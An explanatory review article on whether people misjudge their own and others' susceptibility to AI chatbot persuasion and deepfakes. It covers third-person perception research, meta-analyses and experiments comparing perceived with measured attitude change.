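# Do people misjudge their own and others' vulnerability to AI persuasion and impersonation?

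## What counts as misjudging vulnerability

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now argue with people and produce fake pictures, voices and video of real people. Psychologists, political scientists and communication researchers have run many experiments on how far these systems change opinions and how often their products pass for real. Fewer studies have examined whether people accurately judge their own vulnerability and other people's. These judgments have practical consequences. *The first-person effect*, a paper on how people judge the mass media, gives the example of parents who estimate what advertising does to their children and then decide whether to let them watch it.

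A voter who uses a chatbot most days might tell a pollster that such a program could easily sway the average person's vote, but not their own. Many people answer this way. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much bots (automated accounts, in this case posing as humans) influence themselves and others. They gave others the higher score, both before and after they encountered some of the bots. Communication researchers call this gap third-person perception.

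The voter's reply may be true, even if it sounds conceited. To check it, we need to know exactly what the voter claims to be immune to and which facts the claim should match.

### Persuaded, fooled or harmed

"Vulnerable" can mean that a person can be persuaded, fails to recognise a fake, or is harmed, for instance by losing money. These often happen together, but each also happens without the others. All three happen when a caller with a cloned voice convinces a father that his daughter has had an accident, the father does not notice that the voice is synthetic, and he sends money.

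*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines persuasion as "altering someone's belief, position or opinion on a specific matter", which doesn't require deception. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a large language model, a program that learns to produce fluent language from huge quantities of text. The model argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. Support for the candidate it argued for rose by around 2 to 3 points on a scale of 0 to 100, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). The participants knew that they were talking to an AI and that it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

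Being persuaded also doesn't have to leave people worse off. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had 2,858 people in the UK research political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and their knowledge improved by almost exactly the same amount with both. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes another experiment in which a tailored chat with GPT-4 cut people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20%. Those people were open to persuasion, but most observers would say it did them good.

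Synthetic media are text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a realistic person, real or invented, often to deceive. Impersonation means posing as a specific person or type of person, here with the help of AI. In one study, a language model answered audience questions in the guise of public figures who had appeared on the BBC debate programme *Question Time*. The 948 British respondents found the LLM-impersonated debate contributions "more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original", in the words of the study's title. Respondents who rated the imitation as more authentic had in effect missed a fake, though they lost nothing by it and need not have changed any opinion.

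Recognising a fake does not cancel its influence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made a deepfake of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting to a bribe. In their first experiment, 75 people saw it after a warning that it was a deepfake, and 52 of them said afterwards that they thought it was fake. Of those 52, 28 (54%) still concluded from the video that Carter was guilty. Because Carter was fictional, some of them may have been following the story as the experimenters presented it, which Clark and Lewandowsky could not rule out. Two other papers report similar results. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of 22 studies by Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), describes an experiment in which a deepfake of a politician lowered viewers' opinion of that politician even though they did not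 rate the video as credible. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, participants who heard that the witness in a video was highly credible trusted the video's information more, but thought it just as likely to be a deepfake.

A fake can harm people whom it neither persuades nor deceives. Ching and colleagues give the example of deepfake pornography, which humiliates the person it depicts even when every viewer knows it is fake. A participant in the American focus groups of *Does "distance lend enchantment"?* said that scammers had obtained a client's voice, which the participant attributed to the client's many TikTok and Instagram videos. Someone in the client's position may never hear the fake. So a question such as "how vulnerable are you to AI impersonation?" could concern either the person who answers the phone or the person whose voice is imitated, and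 being good at spotting fakes helps only the person who answers.

### What a judgement has to match

An estimate is mistaken only if there is something that it fails to match, and the benchmark differs for each kind of vulnerability.

For persuasion the ideal benchmark is a comparison that nobody can make directly:

actual influence on a person = their attitude after the message − the attitude they would have held at that moment without it

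Researchers can observe only one of those two attitudes. They get round the problem by dividing people at random into a group that receives the message and a control group that does not. Chance makes the groups alike at the start, so the control group's answers show roughly what the others would have said anyway:

persuasive effect = average attitude in the message group − average attitude in the control group

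An experiment measures an average effect, so it can show that voters as a group are wrong to think themselves immune, but not that a particular voter is wrong. Comparing one person's answers before and after a conversation comes closer, though people sometimes give different answers even when nothing has happened in between.

Whether a guess counts as a misjudgment can depend on the comparison used to measure the actual effect. Lin and colleagues found that the pro-Harris chatbot raised the share of participants who would vote for Harris by 2.1 percentage points compared with the same participants' earlier answers. Compared with people who had talked to the pro-Trump chatbot, the difference was 3.1 points. A participant's guess could match one of these correct figures and miss the other. Clark and Lewandowsky used a control group who watched a version of the film in which the noise of a slot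 machine drowned out the confession. Of those 100 people, 12 still judged Carter guilty on the basis of the video. Without that group, the researchers could easily have attributed every guilty verdict to the deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky note that earlier experiments on deepfake warnings had no such baseline.

The setting changes the answer even more. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered an opening. Four in ten of that group never came across the subject, and the group's attitudes shifted by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). Other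 participants had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the same topic at the end, and their attitudes shifted by 0.36 standard deviations. On one yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. So "a chatbot would hardly move me" is a decent guess for a typical person in everyday use but a poor one for a ten-minute argument, and a pollster can't judge whether it is right without specifying the setting.

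Differences in units also make misjudgment hard to measure. Surveys often ask for perceived influence, meaning how much people believe a message changed them or others, on a scale from 1 to 5. Experiments report actual influence in points out of 100 or in standard deviations. Subtracting one from the other is meaningless, so a proper test has to ask people to predict the same quantity the experiment measures.

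Fakes offer an easier benchmark, because the researcher knows which items are fake. Researchers can compare people's accuracy with chance, which is 50% when the only answers are "real" and "fake". Results vary with the material. Ching and colleagues cite a study in which people did no better than chance at telling deepfake videos from real ones and overrated their own ability, whereas *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* cites work in which people did substantially better than chance. Accuracy alone can mislead. If one video in ten is fake, a person who calls everything real will be right 90% of the time without detecting any fakes. Careful studies therefore separate the ability to tell fakes from real items (sensitivity) from a general leaning towards one answer (response bias). Taking a real video for a fake is also an error. Clark and Lewandowsky twice told some viewers,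 falsely, that a genuine film was a deepfake. Warned viewers who watched an official's confession leaned towards believing the warning. Those who watched a vegan influencer confess to eating meat leaned towards thinking the film was real, much like viewers who had received no warning.

The benchmark for harm is how often it happens, such as the share of people in a population who lose money to an AI impersonator in a year. A forecast of harm is a probability, so no single outcome can refute it. A woman who puts her risk at 1% and is then defrauded may have been right. But if a thousand people each say 1% and fifty of them are defrauded, the group was too optimistic. Attributing these losses to AI also requires knowing how many of the fifty would have fallen for an ordinary caller with a good story. There is little research on that comparison, even in the laboratory. Of the 22 deepfake studies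 that Ching and colleagues reviewed, only six compared deepfakes with other forms of misinformation such as plain text, and their results conflicted.

### Errors about oneself and about others

The voter made two estimates, one about themselves and one about everyone else, and either can be too high or too low. Suppose a conversation with a chatbot moves everybody by exactly 5 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Five respondents guess as follows.

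| Respondent | Guess for self | Guess for others | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | Underrates self |
| B | 5 | 8 | Overrates others |
| C | 3 | 6 | Underrates self, overrates others |
| D | 7 | 10 | Overrates both |
| E | 1 | 4 | Underrates both |

All five show the same gap of 3 points between self and others. A study that recorded only the gap could not distinguish them, although A needs to be more careful and B needs to worry less about others. The absence of a gap doesn't show that someone's guesses are accurate either, since someone who guessed 12 for both would be further from the truth than any of the five.

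### Most people can be below average

In that example everybody moved by the same amount, so any gap had to involve a mistake. Real people move by different amounts, so a gap may be accurate. Suppose ten people talk to a chatbot, and nine of them move 1 point while the tenth moves 11. The mean is 2 points, so if all nine say they moved less than average, they are correct.

*Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average driver?* gives examples of accident records in which about 70% to 90% of drivers were safer than the average driver, although surveys in which most drivers say this of themselves are a standard illustration of human vanity. Most drivers have no accident in the year or three that the records cover, and a minority raise the average number of accidents. Voting intentions after a chat with an AI follow a somewhat similar pattern. David Rand, a senior author of the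 study by Lin and colleagues, said in Free Malaysia Today's *Studies show AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) that about one in 25 of the American respondents switched their vote, and roughly one in ten in Canada and Poland. The great majority of the Americans would have been right to predict that the conversation would not change their vote.

The defence can justify a majority's claim to be less affected than average, but it does not so easily justify a gap between a whole sample's average ratings for self and for the group. Suppose the ten people know the figures, and each reports their own movement and the group's mean. Nine report 1 and 2, and the tenth reports 11 and 2. Both sets of ratings average 2, so there is no gap. If a survey does find a gap, somebody has probably misjudged something, provided that the sample includes the easily moved and the scale can register how far they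 moved.

A gap between how people rate their own vulnerability and how they rate other people's can appear without anyone misjudging either. If a message influences nine people at level 1 and a tenth at level 11, the group average is 2. On a scale that stops at 5, the tenth person can only tick 5, so the average self-rating is 1.4 while the average rating for the group is still 2. All ten people answered as accurately as the form allowed. Davison, who named the third-person effect, wrote that people "tend to overestimate the influence" of mass communication on others, which makes error part of the definition. Ratings of self and others cannot establish that error without a measurement of the communication's actual effect.

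## The third-person effect and whether it appears for AI content

W. Phillips Davison, the sociologist who proposed the third-person effect in 1983, traced the idea to a story he learned around 1950. During the Second World War, Japan had aimed leaflets at a unit of black American soldiers on Iwo Jima, urging them to give up or desert because Japan had no quarrel with them. Davison found no sign that the leaflets had swayed anyone, but the army reshuffled the unit's officers and withdrew the unit the next day. Some years later, Davison asked West German journalists how much newspaper editorials influenced readers. Many answered, without evidence, that editorials had little effect on "people like you and me" but a large one on the ordinary reader.

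The journalists illustrate the perceptual part of Davison's hypothesis, third-person perception. The army illustrates the behavioural part, in which people act on the influence they expect a message to have on others. A leaflet can therefore lead an army to withdraw a unit from battle without persuading any of its soldiers. In *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*, which introduced the hypothesis, Davison suggested that this effect might help explain the fear of heretical propaganda. He had only slight evidence, from four informal surveys of 25 to 35 people each, on a campaign for governor, television advertising to children, early presidential primaries and a presidential campaign. On average, respondents thought others were more open to influence than they were themselves.

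To test the behavioural part, later researchers often subtracted people's rating of the influence on themselves from their rating of the influence on others, and checked whether a larger difference went with more support for censorship. According to *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others*, a paper on support for censorship, this test is unsound, and analysts should treat the two ratings as separate predictors. The difference doesn't show whether both ratings were low or both were high. Researchers who reanalysed 14 earlier studies using separate predictors found that expected influence on others almost always predicted support for censorship more reliably than expected influence on oneself. The commanders on Iwo Jima could therefore have acted out of concern about the leaflets' effect on their men without thinking themselves immune.

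### How large the gap is

All 45 articles that had tested the perceptual part of the third-person effect by 1999 supported it. Paul, Salwen and Dupagne (2000) then pooled 32 published and unpublished studies containing 121 comparisons between self and others. They found an overall effect of r = .50, which by the usual conversion is a difference of a little more than one standard deviation between the two ratings. Of the eight study features they tested, only the kind of message, whether the sample was random, and whether the respondents were students affected the size of the gap. Students and non-random samples produced larger gaps. Paul and colleagues suggested that students may think themselves smarter than other people, but also raised the "more disturbing" possibility that researchers' reliance on students had produced the pattern.

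In *Understanding the third-person perception*, a larger meta-analysis of 372 effect sizes from 106 studies, Sun, Pan and Shen (2008) found that research procedures made no difference to the gap. The gap did depend on whether people would regard the influence as desirable, which had made no significant difference in the 2000 meta-analysis. For desirable messages, such as an advertisement that encourages parents to spend more time with their children, the gap disappeared or slightly reversed.

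One would expect a reversal if people claim whichever answer flatters them. Moser, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *The first-person effect*, suspected that the earlier analysis had missed it because the messages were too varied. A news report on binge drinking can "influence" people by informing them, entertaining them or changing their habits, and a rap song with a worthy message may fail to move people who dislike rap. Advertising has one plain purpose, so they reanalysed the advertising studies alone, then did the same with public service announcements from another meta-analysis. The table gives the gap as Cohen's d, the difference between the two average ratings divided by the standard deviation. A positive figure means that respondents thought others were more influenced than they were themselves.

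| Messages | Gap (d) | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Undesirable, all kinds | 0.86 | Sun and colleagues |
| Ambiguous, all kinds | 0.65 | Sun and colleagues |
| Desirable, all kinds | −0.17 (may be zero) | Sun and colleagues |
| Undesirable advertising | 0.83 | Moser and colleagues |
| Desirable advertising | −0.47 | Moser and colleagues |
| Public service announcements | −0.16 | Moser and colleagues |

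The reversal is real, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the ordinary gap. The figure of −0.47 rests on only seven effect sizes. The figure of −0.16 rests on 33, but the original analysis of those data found −0.09 and no reliable reversal. Moser and colleagues got a clearer result after excluding studies they considered flawed, including some in which admitting the influence meant admitting earlier bad behaviour. They also point out that the question can be confusing, since someone who never drinks cannot sensibly say how much an advertisement against drunk driving influenced them.

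A short review in *Comparing quantum versus Markov random walk models of judgements* reports that the gap also widens as researchers describe the "others" as more socially distant, and as they expand the group from the respondent's home town to the whole nation. Distance may not be the only factor, however. When Douglas McLeod and colleagues (1997) played students violent or misogynistic rap lyrics, the students thought the lyrics would influence themselves least and young people in New York and Los Angeles most. Those young people are distant, but a student might also picture them listening to a lot of rap. Sun and colleagues found that the gap depends on whether the others are a likely audience for the message, as well as on how similar and how vulnerable they seem.

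### Why people might see themselves as the exception

The usual explanation for the third-person effect is self-enhancement. People like to think well of themselves, and most see being easily swayed as a weakness. Moser and colleagues interpret the effect's reversal for desirable messages as support for this explanation.

In *How We See Ourselves and How We See Others*, the psychologist Emily Pronin offers an explanation that relies less on vanity. She argues that people judge others by what they do and themselves by what they think and feel, and that influence often leaves no trace in thoughts and feelings. In one study she describes, Californians followed their party's line on a series of supposed ballot measures. Observers could see this but the voters could not, because when they looked inward they found only their opinions about the measures. The party's endorsement had worked by changing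 how a measure looked to them. A labour measure that Democrats supported, for example, seemed friendly to workers. A person persuaded by a chatbot might likewise look inward and find only good reasons for their view.

Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot*, tested whether people see their own biases as readily as other people's. They described eight well-documented biases, such as taking credit for success while blaming failure on circumstances, to 24 Stanford students. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated their own susceptibility at 5.31 and the average American's at 6.75. The following year, 30 students in the same course compared themselves with their classmates, and the gap was smaller (5.05 against 5.85).

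These 30 students also rated three failings that are easy to notice in oneself: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take). They rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates (5.68 against 5.05), though the difference could be due to chance. If vanity were the only cause, they should have rated themselves better here too.

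Pronin and colleagues then tried to separate the two explanations with 76 travellers at San Francisco airport and a longer list of biases. Independent raters judged how badly each bias reflects on a person and how aware people become of it in themselves. The biases that people seldom notice were mostly the embarrassing ones, so the researchers could not separate the two explanations and concluded that both contribute. The Stanford students' ratings of their parents complicate the introspective account. The students rated their parents as less biased than the average American and, on seven of the eight biases, much like themselves. They could not look into their parents' minds, so closeness or family pride must have played some part.

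A third explanation comes from *Behind the third-person effect* (2001), which reports that people assume more exposure has more effect on others but judge effects on themselves more conditionally. This would account for the students' answers about rap. It also suggests that respondents who believe "everyone" is constantly watching AI videos will think everyone is heavily influenced, whatever their own self-esteem.

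To separate vanity from poor introspection as explanations for the third-person effect, researchers would need messages that vary independently in how well being influenced reflects on a person and in how easily people notice the influence. The two explanations would then lead to different predictions in three of the four combinations.

| Influence | Self-enhancement predicts | Poor introspection predicts |
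|---|---|---|
| Embarrassing, easy to notice | Others rated higher | No gap |
| Embarrassing, hard to notice | Others rated higher | Others rated higher |
| Creditable, easy to notice | Self rated higher | No gap |
| Creditable, hard to notice | Self rated higher | Others rated higher |

Surveys about misinformation and deepfakes mostly ask about influence that is embarrassing and hard to notice. Both accounts predict the same answer for this kind of influence, so a self-other gap in such a survey is not evidence for one over the other.

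### The gap for deepfakes and chatbots

Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University tested for the third-person effect in three studies in the United States and Singapore, published in 2023. Participants in all three thought that deepfakes influenced other people more than them, and that they were better than others at telling deepfakes from real material.

In a preregistered survey of 1,361 people in Switzerland, Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta found a third-person gap of d = 0.77 for deepfakes. This is close to the 0.86 for undesirable messages in general and within the range of 0.72 to 0.94 that Moser and colleagues give for undesirable advertising. The Swiss respondents seem to regard deepfakes much as people have long regarded other media they disapprove of.

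Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Person Effects on the Perceptions of Deepfake Harms Among Seniors*, asked 153 people aged 55 and over about physical, financial, emotional, societal and relational harm from deepfakes. These older respondents also thought others were much more likely to encounter each kind of harm than they themselves were. They considered themselves most susceptible to societal harm, which personal alertness does the least to prevent.

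The third-person effect can reverse when the influence is positive. In a national survey of 1,004 people in the US, *I see a double-edged sword* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that respondents expected to benefit from ChatGPT's positive influence more than other people would. They also thought themselves more capable than others of using it critically, ethically and efficiently. Whether people think AI influences others more than themselves therefore depends on whether researchers ask about being deceived or being helped.

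### Whether a wide gap reflects real skill

Ahmed's third study included a deepfake detection test. If people who claim a large advantage over others actually have one, those with wider third-person gaps should have scored better on it, but they did not.

This is limited evidence against the idea that the gap reflects self-knowledge. Detecting a fake and resisting its influence are different abilities, as Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment showed, so a person could be poor at detection and still be right to feel hard to persuade. Also, if nearly everyone scores close to chance on a detection test, there are few real differences in skill for any rating to predict.

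Rankings give a stronger test because the average percentile within a group has to be close to the 50th, even if a few scores are extreme. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), about 200 participants watched a series of videos and, on average, placed their own performance near the 73rd percentile of people in the study. They expected to score 39.7 on the study's recall measure and expected their peers to score 35.5, but the real average was 45.5. They overestimated their rank because they underestimated other people even more than they underestimated themselves.

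### Why the gap was wider among people with high cognitive ability

In the two studies where Ahmed examined cognitive ability, people who scored high on it showed a wider third-person gap and were more confident in their ability to spot deepfakes.

A plausible reason is that such people have often done better than others at school and at work, and assume that this advantage carries over to unfamiliar tasks. But detecting a deepfake may depend on noticing something odd about a mouth or a voice, which people who reason well are not necessarily good at. Chung and colleagues' survey fits this account. *I see a double-edged sword* reports that the gap between people's confidence in their own use of ChatGPT and their confidence in other people's use was related to how much they believed they knew about it, but not to how much they actually knew.

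Pronin's account suggests a further reason. People who are good at reasoning will find more reasons when they look inward, and may take them as proof that they think independently. Pronin describes a study in which participants chose between a man and a woman for police chief and decided whether street experience or formal education mattered more. They favoured whichever the man had. The more objective participants believed they had been, the more bias they showed. The study did not measure intelligence, so it is an analogy and not direct evidence about Ahmed's participants.

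High cognitive ability does help people with some fakes, which would make it easier for them to keep claiming that they are immune in general. In *Fooled by the fakes*, Ahmed gave some participants cues that a deepfake was not genuine. With the cues, participants of high cognitive ability trusted its claims less. Without the cues, these participants were more likely than others to believe the claim and share it. *Perception and deception* (2023), which compares deepfakes in several formats, reports by contrast that people of high ability were less likely to think deepfakes accurate or to share them. The protection seems to depend on the material and on whether people have been warned, while people's confidence in their own immunity is more general.

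### People who count themselves among the vulnerable

Fu and Li (2026), in *We Are Equally Vulnerable?*, collected 726 questionnaires about AI-generated misinformation and found that respondents recognised that they, too, were easily influenced by it. The more influence respondents perceived, on themselves or on others, the more willing they were to take corrective action, but not restrictive action.

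Admitting vulnerability does not by itself remove the gap. A person who rates their own vulnerability at 4 out of 5 and other people's at 4.5 still claims an advantage. But the result fits poorly with the idea that the public thinks itself immune, because it shows that people are willing to give themselves a high score. The classic research mainly examined the difference between people's scores for themselves and for others.

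In *Cognitive Load, Emotional Asymmetry, and the Third-Person Effect*, Chen and Chiu (2026) examined what widens and narrows the gap. In their first experiment, 497 people in Taiwan each read a false health message in the style of LINE, the country's dominant messaging app. GPT-4 wrote half of the messages, which might cite an invented Harvard report. The researchers adapted the other half from hoaxes collected by Taiwanese fact-checkers, which might cite a relative who works at a hospital. Participants rated the message's influence on themselves and on the general public from 1 to 7, and were tested on telling AI messages from human ones. They got 53.2% right, barely better than guessing.

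People who rated themselves highly on AI literacy, critical thinking and the ability to verify information showed a wider gap. People who found the message hard to judge showed a narrower one, the strongest of the four relationships (a standardised coefficient of −.30, against +.18 to +.24 for the others). Chen and Chiu suggest that when even capable people struggle, they realise that everyone is vulnerable. They predict that the gap may shrink among knowledgeable people as AI improves. Participants with experience of disease also showed a narrower gap for messages about treatments.

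The idea is attractive because it fits the responses of the Stanford students, who claimed no advantage in failings they could see in themselves. *The Bias Blind Spot* also mentions earlier research in which people rated themselves below average at telling jokes and at computer programming, where lack of skill is hard to overlook. Spotting AI messages might become a similar task.

The second half of the Taiwanese study casts doubt on this interpretation. Chen and Chiu gave 378 people either about 15 minutes of training or, for comparison, unrelated travel articles. One group learned how AI systems work and why they invent facts, another learned to use fact-checking sites, and another learned to recognise manipulative tactics such as false urgency. All three kinds of training narrowed the gap, by 0.38 to 0.52 points on the 7-point scale, and made the task feel easier. Training in recognising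 manipulative tactics reduced perceived difficulty the most, by 1.27 points, and narrowed the gap by as much as any other kind. If difficulty kept people humble, making the task easier should have widened the gap.

The training result also conflicts with the finding that AI literacy widens the gap, since lessons in AI literacy narrowed it. This is probably because the first experiment relied on people's own reports of their literacy. People with a high opinion of their abilities will tend to score high on such a scale and also to rate themselves above the public. Lessons and practice, by contrast, may have shown participants how easily they could go wrong. A 2024 survey of 974 internet users in Taiwan partly supports this explanation. Respondents of all generations thought that AI's risks affected others more than themselves. Higher AI literacy went with a smaller gap among Generation X but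 had no clear relationship with it among younger people.

### Does AI weaken the gap?

The third-person effect could shrink as convincing fakes become common. Under the self-enhancement account, people deny being fooled because it is embarrassing, and it is less embarrassing to fall for a fake that fools everybody. Under Pronin's account, people overlook influence they don't notice, but someone who has just failed to tell a synthetic voice from a real one has noticeable evidence of their own vulnerability.

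The evidence for this is weak so far. The Swiss figure for deepfakes is about as large as the figures for older media. In the social bot experiment described in the previous section, participants still rated others as more influenced than themselves after meeting some of the bots, so exposure alone is not enough to remove the gap. Chen and Chiu's participants could hardly tell which messages came from AI, so AI authorship itself is unlikely to have changed their ratings. The gap varied with how hard the task felt, and a well-made human hoax can feel just as hard to judge.

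Differences between the surveys account for much of the apparent conflict. Ahmed asked about deepfakes, as did Vogler and colleagues, and that word suggests a trick that an alert person would see through. Fu and Li asked about AI-generated misinformation, which includes ordinary text that has no face to scrutinise. Huang and colleagues asked about the likelihood of suffering harm, which depends on luck and circumstances as much as on judgement. The comparison group also matters, since the gap shrank when Stanford students compared themselves with classmates instead of the average American.

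Question order and pairing are less likely to explain the gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others. Price and Tewksbury asked some people only about themselves, others only about other people, and a third group about both. Ratings were consistent across the groups, so the gap does not arise just because a questionnaire prompts people to compare.

Differences between samples are harder to rule out as an explanation. Paul, Salwen and Dupagne's finding about students implies that convenience samples exaggerate the gap, and Chen and Chiu recruited participants through university courses, social media advertisements and community organisations. Culture may have the opposite effect. In a survey of 671 students about alcohol advertising and health news, Americans showed a larger gap than South Koreans for undesirable content and a larger reversal for desirable content. If the gap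 differs in size between two countries, the cause may therefore be who answered rather than AI.

An experiment could settle most of this. Researchers would show everyone the same false message, tell a random half that a person wrote it and the other half that an AI did, and ask for the same two ratings. If AI itself narrows the gap, people who believe an AI wrote the message should rate themselves closer to everyone else.

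## Whether people overrate others or underrate themselves

By Davison's definition, people who show the third-person effect overestimate a message's influence on others. But they could be right about others and underestimate its influence on themselves. McLeod and colleagues, who studied the rap lyrics, explained why the distinction matters. If the public exaggerates a message's effect on others, they wrote, the desire to censor it rests on "a flawed foundation". If people instead underestimate its effect on themselves, restrictions may have a sound basis, and the danger is that people expose themselves to the message without realising how it affects them.

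### The three parts of the gap

The gap between the two ratings is always the sum of three parts:

gap = overrating of others + true difference + underrating of self

- overrating of others = perceived influence on others − actual influence on others
- true difference = actual influence on others − actual influence on self
- underrating of self = actual influence on self − perceived influence on self

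When we add the parts, both actual figures cancel and only the perceived ones remain, so we cannot tell from ratings alone which part produced the gap.

Four hypothetical people have talked to the same chatbot. It moved other people by an average of 6 points on a scale of 0 to 100, and all four report a gap of 4 points.

| Person | Actually moved | Guess for self | Guess for others | Overrating of others | True difference | Underrating of self |
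|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Ben | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Carla | 6 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Dev | 9 | 3 | 7 | 1 | −3 | 6 |

Ana judges both herself and others correctly. Ben is right about others but underestimates how easily he is persuaded, while Carla is right about herself but overestimates how easily others are persuaded. Dev's errors add up to 7 points, but the gap is only 4 because Dev was easier to persuade than most people.

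Some real gaps are probably like Ana's. In the early 1990s, many college newspapers printed an advertisement claiming that accounts of the Nazi campaign against the Jews were exaggerated. *Third-Person Effects on Publication of a Holocaust-Denial Advertisement* reports that Jewish students perceived a larger gap than other students did between the advertisement's influence on others and on themselves. A Jewish student who expects such an advertisement to sway others more than themselves is very likely right.

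Shen and colleagues, in *Not All Perceptual Gaps Were Created Equal* (2018), proposed separating the accurate part of a gap from the distorted part. The three-part sum further divides the distorted part into an error about others and an error about oneself.

Lyons (2022), in *Why we should rethink the third-person effect*, compared people's beliefs about their susceptibility to false news with their measured susceptibility, using three nationally representative American surveys with 10,004 respondents. Of those who thought themselves less susceptible than others, 62% to 68% really were less susceptible than average. This is better than guessing, but not by a wide margin, especially if a few very gullible people pull the average up, since most people could then be below it. The result also doesn't show that people were right about how much less susceptible they were.

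When every student in a class rates both themselves and their classmates, the true average is the same for both. Any gap between the average ratings must then come from overrating others, underrating oneself, or both. Researchers can tell which by measuring how much the class actually changed.

### Why the early studies disagreed

In *Perceived impact of defamation*, Cohen, Mutz and colleagues (1988) had students read defamatory newspaper articles, because libel juries have to estimate how far such articles lower other people's opinion of someone. The students thought the articles would affect others more than themselves, and the more distant the others, the larger the difference. The gap also grew when the article came from a source biased against its target. Readers said they discounted such an article themselves but expected it to influence others even more.

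Cohen and colleagues also compared these ratings with measured changes in attitude. The students' ratings of others were closer to the measured change, which suggests that the students underrated the effect on themselves.

Albert Gunther, who had worked on that study, reached the opposite conclusion in 1991. He had one group read a negative newspaper article about an American police chief and rate the chief from −9 to +9. A control group rated the chief without reading the article, and Gunther took the difference between the groups as the actual change in opinion. Readers also estimated, on a separate 19-point scale with "no change" in the middle, how much the article would change their own opinion and other people's. Their estimates for themselves were closer to the measured change. Gunther and Thorson found the same in 1992 with product commercials and public service announcements. Both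 studies suggested that people overestimate the effect on others.

Douglas and Sutton (2004), in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?*, pointed out that all three studies compared ratings of influence on one scale with attitude changes on another.

Suppose, for example, that an article moves everyone by 1.5 points on the attitude scale, and readers mark +1 for themselves and +3 for others on the change scale. If one mark equals one attitude point, readers mainly overrate others, by 1.5 points, and underrate themselves by only half a point. If one mark equals half an attitude point, they are exactly right about others and underrate themselves by one point. Nobody had measured how many attitude points a mark equals, so either conclusion could have been correct. The studies also used different kinds of message, and part of their disagreement may reflect a real difference between those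 messages.

### One set of questions for everything

Douglas and Sutton solved the problem by asking only about attitudes and calculating every change themselves. In their first study, 80 psychology students in New Zealand rated their agreement with six statements about gun control from 1 to 7. They then rated each statement the way they thought their classmates would.

A week later, 65 of the students read an extract from an American gun-rights website and rated the six statements four more times. They gave their own current view, their own view before reading, and their estimates of their classmates' views at both times. Because the classmates were also in the study, the researchers knew how far their views had really moved. The table gives the averages, and higher numbers mean more support for guns.

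| Whose attitude | First session | Recalled in second session | Current in second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | 2.67 | 3.04 | 3.11 |
| Classmates' (as estimated) | 3.75 | 3.46 | 3.79 |

The students' attitudes had moved by 0.45 points (0.44 in the rounded figures above). But they remembered their earlier attitude as 3.04, so by their own account they had moved by only 0.07. They estimated that their classmates had moved by 0.33, slightly but not significantly less than the true change. Of the gap's three parts, overrating of others was −0.12, the true difference was zero, and underrating of self was 0.38, so the whole gap came from the students' error about themselves.

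This design had no control group, so something other than the article could have caused part of the week's change. Douglas and Sutton were also unsure how students had understood the phrase "before reading the material", since answering the first questionnaire might already have changed the students' views. In the second study, they therefore randomly assigned 87 students to read either a message defending fossil fuels or nothing. The readers were 0.51 points more favourable to fossil fuels than the control group. They thought they had moved by 0.18 points and their classmates by 0.54.

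The third study gave 92 friends and relatives of psychology students a message that people would be proud to agree with, a warning that fossil fuels damage the climate. Participants estimated that their own attitudes changed by 0.35 and other people's by 0.70, while the measured change was 0.57. Douglas and Sutton had expected them to overestimate their own change, because other psychologists had found that people exaggerate how generously they will behave.

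Four years later, Douglas and Sutton (2008) repeated the design with 96 students at a British university in *The hidden impact of conspiracy theories*. Half of the students read eight points casting doubt on the official account of Princess Diana's death, such as a claim that witnesses heard a bang before the crash. All the students rated five statements, including one that rogue members of the British secret service had killed her. The readers reported that their own views had changed by 0.15 and thought their classmates' views had changed by 0.71. The measured change was 0.93.

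| Message | Actual change | Perceived change in self | Perceived change in others | Overrating of others | Underrating of self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For guns | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.33 | −0.12 | 0.38 |
| For fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Against fossil fuels | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Diana conspiracy theories | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.71 | −0.22 | 0.78 |

People consistently underestimate how much they themselves are influenced, while their estimates of others are sometimes slightly too high and sometimes slightly too low. Douglas and Sutton concluded that support for censorship may rest on a realistic view of how much others change and an overly favorable view of oneself.

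### The error about oneself is an error of memory

In this design, people underrate themselves only if they misremember their earlier attitude. The calculation makes this plain:

underrating of self = (current − earlier) − (current − recalled) = recalled − earlier

The current attitude cancels out of the comparison. A student who remembers the old attitude as too close to the new one will seem to deny the message's influence, whether or not they feel immune to it. They may have forgotten what they ticked a week earlier, or assumed that their opinions on guns don't change much. Douglas and Sutton cite earlier research in which people who had changed their minds underestimated the size of the change.

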